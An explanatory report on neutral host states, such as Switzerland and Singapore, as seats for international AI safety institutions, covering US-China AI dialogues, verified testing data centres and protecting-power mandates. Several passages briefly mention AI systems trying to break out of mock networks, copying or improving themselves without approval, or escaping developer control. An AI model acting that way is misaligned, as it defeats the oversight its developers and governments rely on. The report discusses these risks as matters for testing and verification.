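# Neutral host states and intermediaries for AI safety institutions

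## What is a neutral host, and what could it do for an AI safety institution?

A neutral host is a state that is not part of a dispute between other states and gives them somewhere to meet, or somewhere to base an organisation they run together. Switzerland and Austria have done this for generations, which is why Geneva and Vienna have so many international organisations. The same idea now comes up for artificial intelligence (AI). An international AI safety institution might examine powerful AI systems for dangerous abilities, pass on warnings about accidents, or simply keep officials from rival countries talking. It would need a host state, the state where it is located.

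The rivals who matter most here are the United States and China. In July 2026, five people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the two governments would hold talks in September on the risks from each other's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). By 26 September they had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Each government worries about what the other is building and wants to keep its own work secret. They can take turns hosting a few days of talks, but a permanent office or a building full of computers has to stand in one country. If that country is the United States or China, one of the rivals will control the site.

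### Neutrality in law

In law, neutrality is the status of a state that takes no part in a war between others, a narrower meaning than the everyday one of not taking sides. It carries duties of abstention and impartiality. The main text is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), agreed at The Hague, and its first nine articles contain most of the rules relevant to hosting.

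Article 1 makes a neutral's territory inviolable. Under Articles 2 to 4, the belligerents (the states at war) may not move troops or convoys of munitions and supplies across it. They also may not set up a wireless station there to communicate with their forces, or use one they built there before the war for purely military purposes if it was not open for public messages. They may not form fighting units or open recruiting offices there. Article 5 requires the neutral not to allow any of these acts on its territory, but under Article 6 it is not responsible for individuals who cross the border on their own to enlist.

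Articles 7 to 9 are closer to the problems of a technology like AI. A neutral state has no duty to stop the export of arms, or anything else useful to an army, to a belligerent. Nor must it cut off either side's access to telegraph and telephone lines. But if it restricts any of this, Article 9 requires it to apply the restriction to both sides equally and to ensure that private companies with telegraph and telephone lines do the same. A neutral can therefore let its gunmakers sell to both armies or ban sales to both, but it cannot ban sales to only one. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) explains in *Neutrality* (2026) that the equal-treatment rule applies to private exports, while the state must not supply either side from its own stocks.

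AI chips are easily compared to the munitions in the convention, and data centres to its telegraph lines, but these are only analogies. A more basic limit is that the convention governs wars. Under Article 20, it applies only between states that have joined it, and only if every belligerent has joined. The FDFA regards the law of neutrality as customary law, which reaches further than the treaty, but it still limits that law to wars between states and excludes operations that the UN Security Council has authorised.

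Because the United States and China are not at war, no article of the convention obliges Switzerland to give both of them the same visas, chips or welcome, and none deals with hosting conferences or organisations in any case. Peacetime conduct falls under the *policy* of neutrality, the FDFA's term for whatever a neutral state does on its own initiative to keep its neutrality predictable and credible. Such a policy can be very steady, but governments can change it.

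### Neutral, non-aligned or merely acceptable

Permanent neutrality is a standing commitment to stay neutral in all wars and to join no military alliance. Switzerland's formally dates from 20 November 1815, when Austria, Britain, Portugal, Prussia and Russia recognised it in the Treaty of Paris and guaranteed Swiss territory, according to Swissinfo. Austria's dates from 26 October 1955. The two-article *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955) commits the country never to join a military alliance or permit foreign military bases on its soil. What these commitments require has been disputed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

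Singapore makes no such promise. It is non-aligned, meaning that it stays out of formal alliances, but this is a policy and gives it no legal status. Under a 1990 memorandum, American forces use its air and naval bases and receive logistical support there. The two governments extended the arrangement by 15 years in 2019, according to the defence ministry's *Singapore and the US Renew Memorandum of Understanding* (MINDEF, 2019). The Diplomat (2025) also counted three Singaporean air force detachments in the United States, two in Arizona and one in Idaho. These arrangements would be very hard to reconcile with a law like Austria's. At the time of the renewal, the journalist Dewey Sim reported one maritime observer's view that China would probably regard it with some trepidation.

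Singapore nevertheless maintains working relations with both powers on AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls its position "selective alignment" and argues that outsiders, who cannot verify the inner workings of an AI system, rely on whoever has a reputation for sound certificates and audits, as Singapore does. If that is right, a host can earn trust more through competence than through neutrality. But much of the evidence concerns commercial data and AI services in Southeast Asia, and handing over a secret model requires far more trust than accepting an audit certificate.

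Some states clearly belong to one side, but the other side accepts them anyway. Norway is in NATO, the American-led military alliance, and has a long record as a go-between. Qatar is a more extreme case. Its Al Udeid air base is the regional headquarters of US Central Command. The White House's executive order *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* commits the United States to regard any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American peace and security. It also praises Qatar as a mediator (a third party that takes part in negotiations and proposes terms).

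Iran struck Qatar during the US-Iran war of 2026. Even so, the Qataris took on an outsized role behind the scenes while Pakistan brokered the talks in public, according to sources in *Hit by Tehran during war, Qatar quietly aids US-Iran diplomacy* (Ghanem and Hendawi, 2026). An official said Iranian negotiators were in Doha at the end of October to continue talks on ending the war (*Iranian negotiators in Doha to continue talks to end the US-Iran war*, Arab News, 2026).

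Iran presumably found Qatar useful because Washington listened to its government and Qatar had its own reasons to want the war to end, but Iran can hardly have thought it neutral. For talks, then, it can be enough that both sides accept the intermediary. Whether that is also enough for a host country depends on what the rivals want to put there.

### Meetings, secretariats and testing facilities

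Hosting a dialogue is the least demanding role for a neutral state. The host admits both delegations, including people it might otherwise keep out, provides a room, and stays quiet about what happens there. Diplomats call this "good offices", meaning help that a third state gives to parties in dispute without proposing terms, from providing a meeting room to carrying messages. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) counts neutrality among the factors that enable Switzerland to provide it. If a host falls out of favour, the next meeting can be held elsewhere for little more than the cost of travel.

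A secretariat, the permanent staff that runs an organisation between meetings of its members, can't move so easily. American and Chinese officials who work together there for five years need residence permits, schools for their children, and some assurance that the local police won't search their files when relations sour. The organisation and its host usually sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that sets out immunities, entry rights and how disputes are settled. The host mainly supplies legal protection, which it has to maintain for decades, through changes of government and quarrels on which it may have its own views.

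A testing facility, where staff examine AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, needs more from its host than a conference does. Evaluators run a model on specialised chips and set it tasks. They might ask it to help make a pathogen, or place it in a mock computer network and watch whether it tries to break out. This takes a great deal of electricity and compute, the computing power, mostly from such chips, used to train or run AI models. Most candidate hosts would have to import the chips, possibly under export controls (laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or services abroad). They would also have to provide more secrecy than a conference hotel can, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, has the model.

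The secrecy has to protect both sides. The country whose model is being tested fears that its weights will leak, and the country running the tests fears that the questions will, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, says both fears can be intense.

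Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) called on governments and companies to build "trusted neutral clusters", groups of chips on which outside auditors could analyse a model without leaking its weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how such a site could be laid out as a room inside a room. The side that runs the tests supplies, guards and operates the chips in the inner room. Someone the model's owner trusts controls the outer room, blocks stray wires and radio signals (perhaps with a large metal cage), and makes sure that nobody leaves with a storage device. Bribery could still defeat these protections, but the owner already faces that risk at its own facilities.

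Neither precaution strictly requires a neutral country, but Harack and colleagues add one as a second layer. In their "neutral mutually verified data center", both rivals inspect and monitor everything, nothing goes in or out unless both agree, and the host state has no strong ties to either. Each rival might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with a memory if someone attacks the building, which is a lot for any government to accept on its own territory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see too much, or alongside ordinary computing, which makes measurements such as power draw harder to interpret.

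These designs are still proposals. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that construction could plausibly start immediately, but that the main technical barriers were security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

### The argument for a neutral seat

Put together, the case for neutral hosting runs roughly like this:

1. Rivals would gain from a shared AI safety institution.
2. Neither will rely on one that sits on the other's soil.
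3. A neutral host removes that fear.
4. So an institution in a neutral country can outlive a rupture between its members.

The least disputed part is probably that the rivals would gain. Scientists from several countries argued in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that competitors have an interest in sharing safety research that gives almost no competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety. Other safety research surely does give an edge, and the comparison with aircraft is weaker for that research.

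Rivals have good reason to fear putting hardware on each other's soil. Harack and colleagues describe what a host state can do even to a data centre that foreigners guard, as states guard their own embassies. The host can seize the site by force, limit which people and equipment enter, and monitor the signals that come out. It can usually claim legal jurisdiction too, because the data centre is on its territory. If the agreement collapses, the host may end up with the machines. The fear is weaker for an office. The United Nations has its headquarters in New York, and the Soviet Union stayed a member throughout the Cold War, so rivals will evidently accept each other's soil for some purposes.

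A neutral host can seize, exclude and eavesdrop like any other state, so the case for one depends mostly on whether rivals have less reason to fear that it will. Switzerland, for example, has no obvious reason to steal an American model for China or a Chinese one for the United States. Still, a neutral government has its own interests and suppliers, and either rival may pressure it. Harack and colleagues judge that a neutral state might be one of the best overall options for a verification site, but their design limits how far the rivals must trust the host by giving the rivals control of the doors. They also suggest several sites in different countries, so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening to shut one down.

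Neutral hosts also tend to have other strengths, so it is hard to say which one a nervous government would be relying on. In *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research* (Diplomatic Courier, 2019), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger proposed an international AI research hub in Switzerland and listed Swiss neutrality alongside stability, self-reliance and experience in running processes with many parties.

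A neutral address is not enough for the last step, outliving a rupture. It protects an institution from threats that come through the address, such as a refused visa or a raid, but the institution can still lose its members, its money or its ability to decide. Harack and colleagues suggest that location might help keep members from leaving, because a state that has put part of its compute in a neutral country stands to lose it by withdrawing. This depends on having something valuable on the site, so it would do little for a secretariat, where a departing member leaves little of value behind.

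### Three tests of resilience

Resilience here means getting through a political rupture, such as an invasion, a round of sanctions or a break in diplomatic relations. An institution is resilient if, afterwards:

- the rivals remain members;
- the institution still makes decisions;
- its work continues.

A body can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Two rivals might keep their seats largely to obstruct each other, which is easy under a consensus rule because any one member can block a decision. Staff might continue old programmes for years while the members agree on nothing new. Or the work might go more smoothly because one rival has left, in which case the institution may be doing some good but no longer connects the two.

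A dialogue succeeds if both sides attend, agree on a date and an agenda for the next round, and discuss the substance. A testing facility has to meet a much higher standard. It would have to keep receiving new models from both rivals, agreeing on new tests as the models improve, and running them on chips that somebody is still willing to supply. Because AI changes so fast, a facility that holds only last year's models has failed, even if both countries still officially take part.

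When an organisation in Vienna survives a crisis, its host's neutrality may have saved it, or its members may simply have wanted to keep it. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at organisations that survived in a rival's territory and at organisations that stopped functioning despite being in neutral capitals.

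## Where do rivals meet on AI safety now, and who has proposed neutral seats?

As of December 2026, the American and Chinese governments discuss AI mainly in each other's cities. They met once in Geneva, in 2024, and the talks went badly. Neutral and non-aligned countries still host much of the surrounding activity, including unofficial meetings of experts, United Nations conferences and the next major AI summit. A neutral testing facility has been proposed but not built.

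### Experts who meet without their governments

In July and October 2023, staff from the North American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met in Geneva with Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly on Middle Eastern conflicts, convened the meetings. Participants discussed the risks of AI and how to get more money into safety research. The public learned of the meetings only when Madhumita Murgia reported them in the Financial Times in January 2024.

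Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states Track II dialogue. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has run one with Tsinghua on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks let people look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, while the governments can deny everything. His colleague Ryan Hass said that some rounds seem to achieve nothing, and then progress jumps suddenly. Asked what had held the dialogue back, Edelman said that the two governments did not trust each other, so it relied on mutual interest. If so, the choice of city probably had little to do with the dialogue's survival.

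Other unofficial talks have taken place without a neutral host country. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. They met at an English country house in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing they agreed on some of the most specific language from any of these forums, a set of "red lines" that included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval.

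Track 1.5 dialogues mix serving officials with outsiders. About 40 Chinese and American representatives held one in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). A department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee hosted it with the Asia Society, an American non-profit. The subjects included healthcare, AI and food security.

Singapore has probably made the most of being acceptable to both China and the United States. In April 2025 its government gathered more than 100 researchers from companies, universities and public institutes in several countries, including those two. It helped that many of them were already in Singapore that week for one of the field's main scientific conferences. The resulting *Singapore Consensus*, the forerunner of the 2026 edition, divided safety research into three kinds of work: measuring a system's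 risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them once they are in use. So many people could agree on it partly because a list of research priorities commits no government to anything.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

A meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in California in November 2023 led to the first government talks between the two countries on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They held no second round before Biden left office.

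Hass, who has handled China policy inside the US government, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting should achieve. Hass advised settling both before the next attempt. That seems right, though better preparation might only have revealed the disagreement sooner. China wanted to discuss the chips it could not buy, while the United States wanted to discuss dangers and leave the chips out, and meeting in Switzerland doesn't help much to resolve that disagreement.

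The one concrete result of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC) that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have helped prepare for this statement. One bad meeting in Geneva is weak evidence about the city as a venue, but it does show that a neutral location can't make up for the lack of an agreed agenda.

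### Washington and Beijing deal directly

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The detailed work took place in New York. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal left out controls on chip exports, which had divided the two sides in Geneva. Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

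China's commerce ministry treats that conversation as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism". This gives the AI talks an existing structure that includes senior people, but it also ties them to the trade relationship, so they could easily end if the trade truce collapsed.

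A few days later, Xi's state visit to Washington produced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have written little down together, and each published its own text. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are nearly identical. One trivial difference is that the American text has "SI" wherever the Chinese text has "AI". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, but the Chinese text does not use it.

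Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A model that escapes its developer's control would presumably count. It is less clear whether theft of model weights by the other side's spies would, or a cyberattack in which criminals used a Chinese model. The two governments also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

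On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover the alerts and also exchanges of good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging advice on how to test is much easier than testing each other's models, because each country's evaluators can describe their methods in general terms without revealing their test questions or their models.

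Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. The Reuters report of his remarks, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gives only this American account of the agreement. If both governments keep the agreement, it goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but it doesn't extend to shared rules. At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

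Under the September agreement, the new dialogue was due to meet in November, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" it. But the Reuters report describes an understanding between the two presidents and mentions no separate session of officials. AI seems to have come up between the leaders in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round there or anywhere else.

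Direct contact is quick, involves people who can make decisions, and has already withstood some strain. The leaders met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. They also met despite an ongoing scandal at Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips, over its chief executive's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy.

This arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their tariff truce runs only to 10 January 2027. They expect to meet in Miami in December for the fourth time this year, and if they do, all their 2026 meetings will have been in the United States or China. This works while each leader is glad to host the other, and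 the case for a permanent neutral body is mostly about what happens when they no longer are.

### Where the trade negotiators went

These two governments began their 2025 trade talks during a tariff war, and their negotiators chose to meet in a third country every time, so the talks are a useful test of how much formal neutrality matters to them.

| Month in 2025 | City | Position of the host state |
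|---|---|---|
| May | Geneva | Permanently neutral |
| June | London | NATO member |
| July | Stockholm | NATO member since 2024 |
| September | Madrid | NATO member |
| October | Kuala Lumpur | Non-aligned |

China sent its negotiators to the capitals of three US military allies in a row. Kuala Lumpur was probably chosen because Trump was about to attend a summit of Southeast Asian leaders there. The talks started in Geneva when relations were at their worst, so a neutral city may have made the first step easier, but any competent host seems to have been good enough after that.

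The list provides plenty of information about venues for short talks but very little about where either country would leave a computer holding its best model.

### The bodies that everyone, or nearly everyone, can join

Geneva's strongest claim as a host today is as a seat for the United Nations. On 6 and 7 July 2026 it hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with its US dialogue running alongside (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.*, 2026). The United States sent a White House adviser to the Geneva meeting, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

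Both rivals came, but with very different levels of enthusiasm. Tanner and colleagues report that experts who discussed the event later that month were fairly positive about it, and that several saw it as a real opportunity for poorer countries to influence the rules. Others found the discussion abstract. In the consultations beforehand, governments put building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum with that membership will probably spend much of its time on access to the technology, which is a worthwhile subject but a separate one from whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen.

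The Global Dialogue is not tied to Geneva either. Its second session, in New York in May 2027, is the last under its current mandate. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a longer remit of three years. Its 40 members come from every region, and Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel has another way to be neutral, which does not depend on location. It declined to recommend policies in its first report, on the ground that this would politicise the evidence.

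Geneva will also host the next large AI summit, due in June 2027. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of those host countries is legally neutral, and the first three are American allies. China still attended the Bletchley summit and signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI together with the United States. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025. They objected to its content, so a different location would probably not have changed their decision.

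China is meanwhile building an organisation at home. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi took up the idea at that year's APEC summit. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and the tentative plan is to put the headquarters there. The most important absentee is the United States, which has its own group, Pax Silica, to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the summer, including the European Union.

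Tanner and colleagues see the Shanghai organisation as an attempt at an alternative structure for governing AI. It also challenges the view that an international AI body needs neutral ground, since 29 governments evidently don't mind that its seat is in China. Presumably they want Chinese models, training and investment, and Shanghai is an excellent place to get them. But an organisation can attract dozens of members this way without helping to connect the two countries that build the most powerful systems.

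### A Swiss hub, a CERN or an IAEA

Fischer and Wenger proposed their Swiss hub for AI research in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They worried that research was becoming concentrated in a few large companies and that governments had begun to treat AI as a contest between nations. They wanted a centre for basic research, open to scientists from many countries and committed to peaceful uses. Swiss neutrality would reassure governments that no great power was running it. The proposal came before anyone was seriously asking how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and it would need considerable redesign to serve that purpose.

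What Switzerland actually set up was more modest. In January 2024, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Swiss foreign ministry and the country's two federal institutes of technology launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with partners that included Data Science Africa and a European supercomputing consortium. It gives researchers who lack computing power access to supercomputers and expertise, for projects such as better farming and weather forecasts in Africa. (How far Swiss machines could stretch to testing frontier models is a separate question, which depends mostly on chips.)

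ICAIN shows that Switzerland can bring institutions together and share its computers. It is weak evidence that Switzerland could host rivals, because none of the participants has to worry that another will steal its work. Unlike a Kenyan agronomist who runs a crop model in Lugano, an American company asked to leave its newest system in a building with Chinese inspectors would have to worry about theft.

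Two other proposals borrow the names of famous organisations. A "CERN for AI" would copy the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, where many countries pay for machines that none would build alone. The phrase can mean anything from a European rival to the American companies to a global laboratory that works only on safety. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues described such a safety laboratory, which they called the AI Safety Project, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They saw two main weaknesses. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and the companies might refuse it access to their best models for security reasons. CERN mostly avoids such security concerns because it publishes its results and does no military work. An AI laboratory could promise the same, but then it could not study the most dangerous models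 very closely.

An "IAEA for AI" would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested something like it in May 2023. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that projects above a certain level of capability or computing power should come under an international authority able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use.

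The idea is still popular. Edelman heard it in the corridors of a UN conference in Geneva in 2026 and granted that it had "great clarity", but was sceptical for two reasons. Governments already struggle to keep up with AI, and international organisations are usually slower still. Private companies also invented most of this technology and still control it, and a body made up only of governments would exclude them by default. Edelman expected overlapping arrangements instead, with the talks between Washington and Beijing prominent among them. Neither objection has much to do with where the agency would sit, since inspectors would need access to companies whether they were based in Vienna or Nairobi.

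### Who would test whose models?

The neutral data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues is still the closest thing to a published plan for a jointly trusted site in a third country. Their design is far from having a named host country, a budget and two willing governments.

Governments now test AI models at home or with friendly countries, not with rivals. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements in 2024 to evaluate OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing and that nobody has explained how the two arrangements fit together. If this is still unsettled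 inside one government, a joint scheme with China is presumably some way off.

Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of government AI safety institutes in 2024. Singapore has helped lead its joint tests, in which several institutes try the same methods on the same models and compare results. China is not a member. In July 2026, a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative at a UN-sponsored AI summit in Geneva, inviting organisations everywhere to pool their tests and resources. Each rival therefore belongs to a shared evaluation effort that doesn't include the other. A neutral state could try to connect the two efforts, and Singapore looks better placed to do so than Switzerland because it belongs to the network and is on good terms with Beijing.

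### Which work rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether working together in each area would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. The two areas that came out best were shared protocols for handling AI safely and research on ways to verify that a country is keeping an agreement.

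A method for confirming how many chips a data centre is running does little to make anyone's model more capable, and it is more useful if both sides helped design it, because neither has to wonder what the other hid in it. Protocols are mostly written procedures, so they also do little to advance capabilities. The incident channel of September 2026 belongs in this group, which may be one reason the two governments could agree on it within a week of Bessent's proposal.

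Shared infrastructure is harder because if two countries use the same computers or safety software, each gets a chance to plant a flaw or look for one. The weaker partner may also gain computing power or know-how that the stronger one has been trying to keep from it. Evaluations are risky for a different reason. To test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, evaluators must know what real help would look like and be good at getting the model to give it. An evaluator who teaches a rival to do this well also teaches it how to get dangerous work out of its own models, and the results reveal what each country's systems can and can't yet do.

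Rivals can most safely share verification research and protocols, which need little more than a meeting room in a city such as London or Shenzhen. A neutral site would be most valuable for shared computers and joint evaluations, but it would address only the risks posed by the host country, since a Chinese evaluator working beside an American one would learn as much in Geneva as in California.

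## What does a protecting power do between states that have broken relations?

When two countries break off diplomatic relations, their ambassadors go home, but they may still have citizens and buildings in each other's territory and disputes to settle. A protecting power is a third state that looks after one country's interests in the other. It may renew passports for that country's citizens who live there, take charge of its empty embassy and carry messages between the two governments. The United States and China don't need a protecting power while they have embassies in each other's capitals and a channel for AI incidents. If a crisis closed all of these, they would probably turn to one.

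### Who asks, who agrees and what changes hands

Articles 45 and 46 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* set the peacetime rules. Article 45 applies once relations have ended, or once a government has recalled its embassy staff, even temporarily. The receiving state, where the embassy stands, must keep protecting the building, its contents and its archives, even if the two countries are fighting each other. The state that has left may give custody of all this to a third state, and may also ask that state to protect its interests and its citizens. In both cases the receiving state must accept the third state, as the legal commentary *Breach of Relations and Protection of Interests* sets out. Under Article 46, a state may temporarily protect the interests of a country that has no embassy there in the first place, if that country requests it and the receiving state consents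 beforehand.

Three governments therefore have to agree to the mandate. Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador on 5 April 2024, after Ecuadorian forces entered the Mexican embassy without permission. Both governments then asked Switzerland to represent them. Switzerland signed an agreement with Mexico on 15 June and one with Ecuador on 24 June, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Mexico and Ecuador* (2024). Although both countries wanted the arrangement, the second agreement was signed eleven weeks after the break.

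Some mandates never start. In April 2019 the United States asked Switzerland to represent it in Venezuela, and Switzerland signed an agreement, but Swissinfo reported that the mandate still needed approval from Nicolás Maduro's government. In 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine.

A protecting power's work varies a lot. In Tehran, Swiss staff handle consular business for American citizens, including passport applications and changes of civil status. Mexico and Ecuador use their own staff for this work, as do Russia and Georgia. These staff work in an "interests section", an office formally under Swiss protection. The British found this solution in 1965, when nine African countries broke off relations with them over Rhodesia. Britain's protecting power declared the British diplomats members of its own embassy so they could keep their immunity and stay. Cuban diplomats later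 spent more than two decades in their old embassy building in Washington as a section of the Swiss embassy.

The two sides need not choose the same protector. Switzerland represents the United States in Tehran, but Pakistan represents Iran in Washington.

A mandate normally ends when the two countries restore relations, as the United States and Cuba did in 2015. Switzerland represented Saudi Arabia and Iran in each other's capitals from 2017 until they restored relations in 2023. Since the arrangement depends on consent, either government can presumably end it sooner.

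Article 45 does not require the third state to be neutral. Snopes' *Here's How Countries in Conflict, Like Iran and the US, Still Talk* (2020) notes that Sweden has long represented the United States in North Korea. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, and the Czech Republic was already a member when it took on the American mandate in Syria. North Korea and Syria must have known that both countries were aligned with the West, but they found them acceptable.

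### The wartime mandate

In wartime, a protecting power has a different mandate. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands, make it responsible for checking that the enemy follows the rules. Its delegates may visit prison camps and talk to prisoners without a guard listening. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines a protecting power in this context as a neutral state, or another state outside the conflict, that one side has designated and the enemy has accepted, and that has agreed to do the work.

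Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, was meant to make it easier to appoint protecting powers. Article 5 requires the parties to set up the system from the beginning of the conflict. If they fail, the ICRC can ask each side for a list of at least five states it would accept, then approach any state that appears on both lists, so the enemies never have to speak to each other. If there is still no agreement, they are supposed to accept the ICRC or a similar organisation as a substitute, although the substitute also needs their consent. China has joined the protocol, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

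The same article separates this mandate from the diplomatic one. Two states at war may appoint wartime protecting powers even if their embassies are open or a third state already represents one of them under the Vienna rules. The separation also means that a diplomatic mandate like the Swiss one in Tehran includes no right to inspect prison camps.

States have used the wartime system in only about five conflicts since 1949: Suez in 1956, the French-Tunisian fighting at Bizerte and India's seizure of Goa in 1961, the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Falklands in 1982. This is partly because enemies must agree on a protecting power in the first days of a war, and some of them deny that it is a war. In Korea and Vietnam, rival governments each claimed to be the only legitimate one, and accepting the other's protecting power might have looked like recognition. Article 5 says that an appointment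 does not affect anyone's legal status, but that may not reassure a government worried about appearances. Also, most wars since 1949 have been civil wars, to which the system does not apply.

The ICRC probably matters as much as any of this. It has trained delegates, visits prisoners anyway, and by its own account has come to be recognised as the substitute for a protecting power. Governments therefore have little reason to spend weeks arguing about whether Sweden or Brazil should be appointed. AI has no equivalent organisation ready to take on this role.

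### The Swiss mandates in numbers

Switzerland first acted as a protecting power in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, when it looked after the interests of Bavaria and Baden in France. By the Second World War it held 219 mandates for 35 governments, including the main powers on both sides. Sweden, the other common choice, held 114. Between 1948 and 1973 Switzerland held between 4 and 24 mandates at a time, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*. It held six in January 2020, and the FDFA's *Good offices* (2026) reports eight in February 2026.

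Three of Switzerland's eight protecting power mandates involve Iran. Switzerland represents the United States in Iran, and Iran in Egypt and Canada. It also represents Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia, Mexico in Ecuador and Ecuador in Mexico, and Ecuador in Venezuela.

The fall from 219 mandates to eight reflects lower demand in quieter times, not a collapse of trust in the Swiss. A world war makes dozens of countries break off relations at once, and every pair of enemies can create two mandates. With so few mandates now, the Swiss get far less practice, and their reputation as messengers rests heavily on one embassy in Tehran.

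The American record shows the value of neutrality more clearly. The United States used to be a very popular protecting power, accepting 54 mandates between 1914 and 1917 from countries on both sides of the First World War. It had to give them up when it joined the war, and it has secured only one since 1945. Any state can be acceptable today, but a government choosing a protector for the next war wants one that will stay out of it, and permanent neutrality is a fairly good sign that a state will.

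### Washington and Tehran, January 2020

Switzerland has been the American protecting power in Iran since 21 May 1980, according to the FDFA's *Representations* (2026). The United States had broken relations with Iran the month before, during the hostage crisis at its embassy. After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Swiss diplomats carried messages meant to prevent clashes between American and Iranian forces. In December 2019 they ran a prisoner exchange in a hangar at Zurich airport, with the American envoy and the Iranian foreign minister in separate rooms.

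On 3 January 2020, American missiles killed Qassem Soleimani outside Baghdad airport. Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, which ran Iran's military operations abroad, and was one of the country's most powerful people. Immediately after confirming his death, the United States sent Iran a message through the Swiss.

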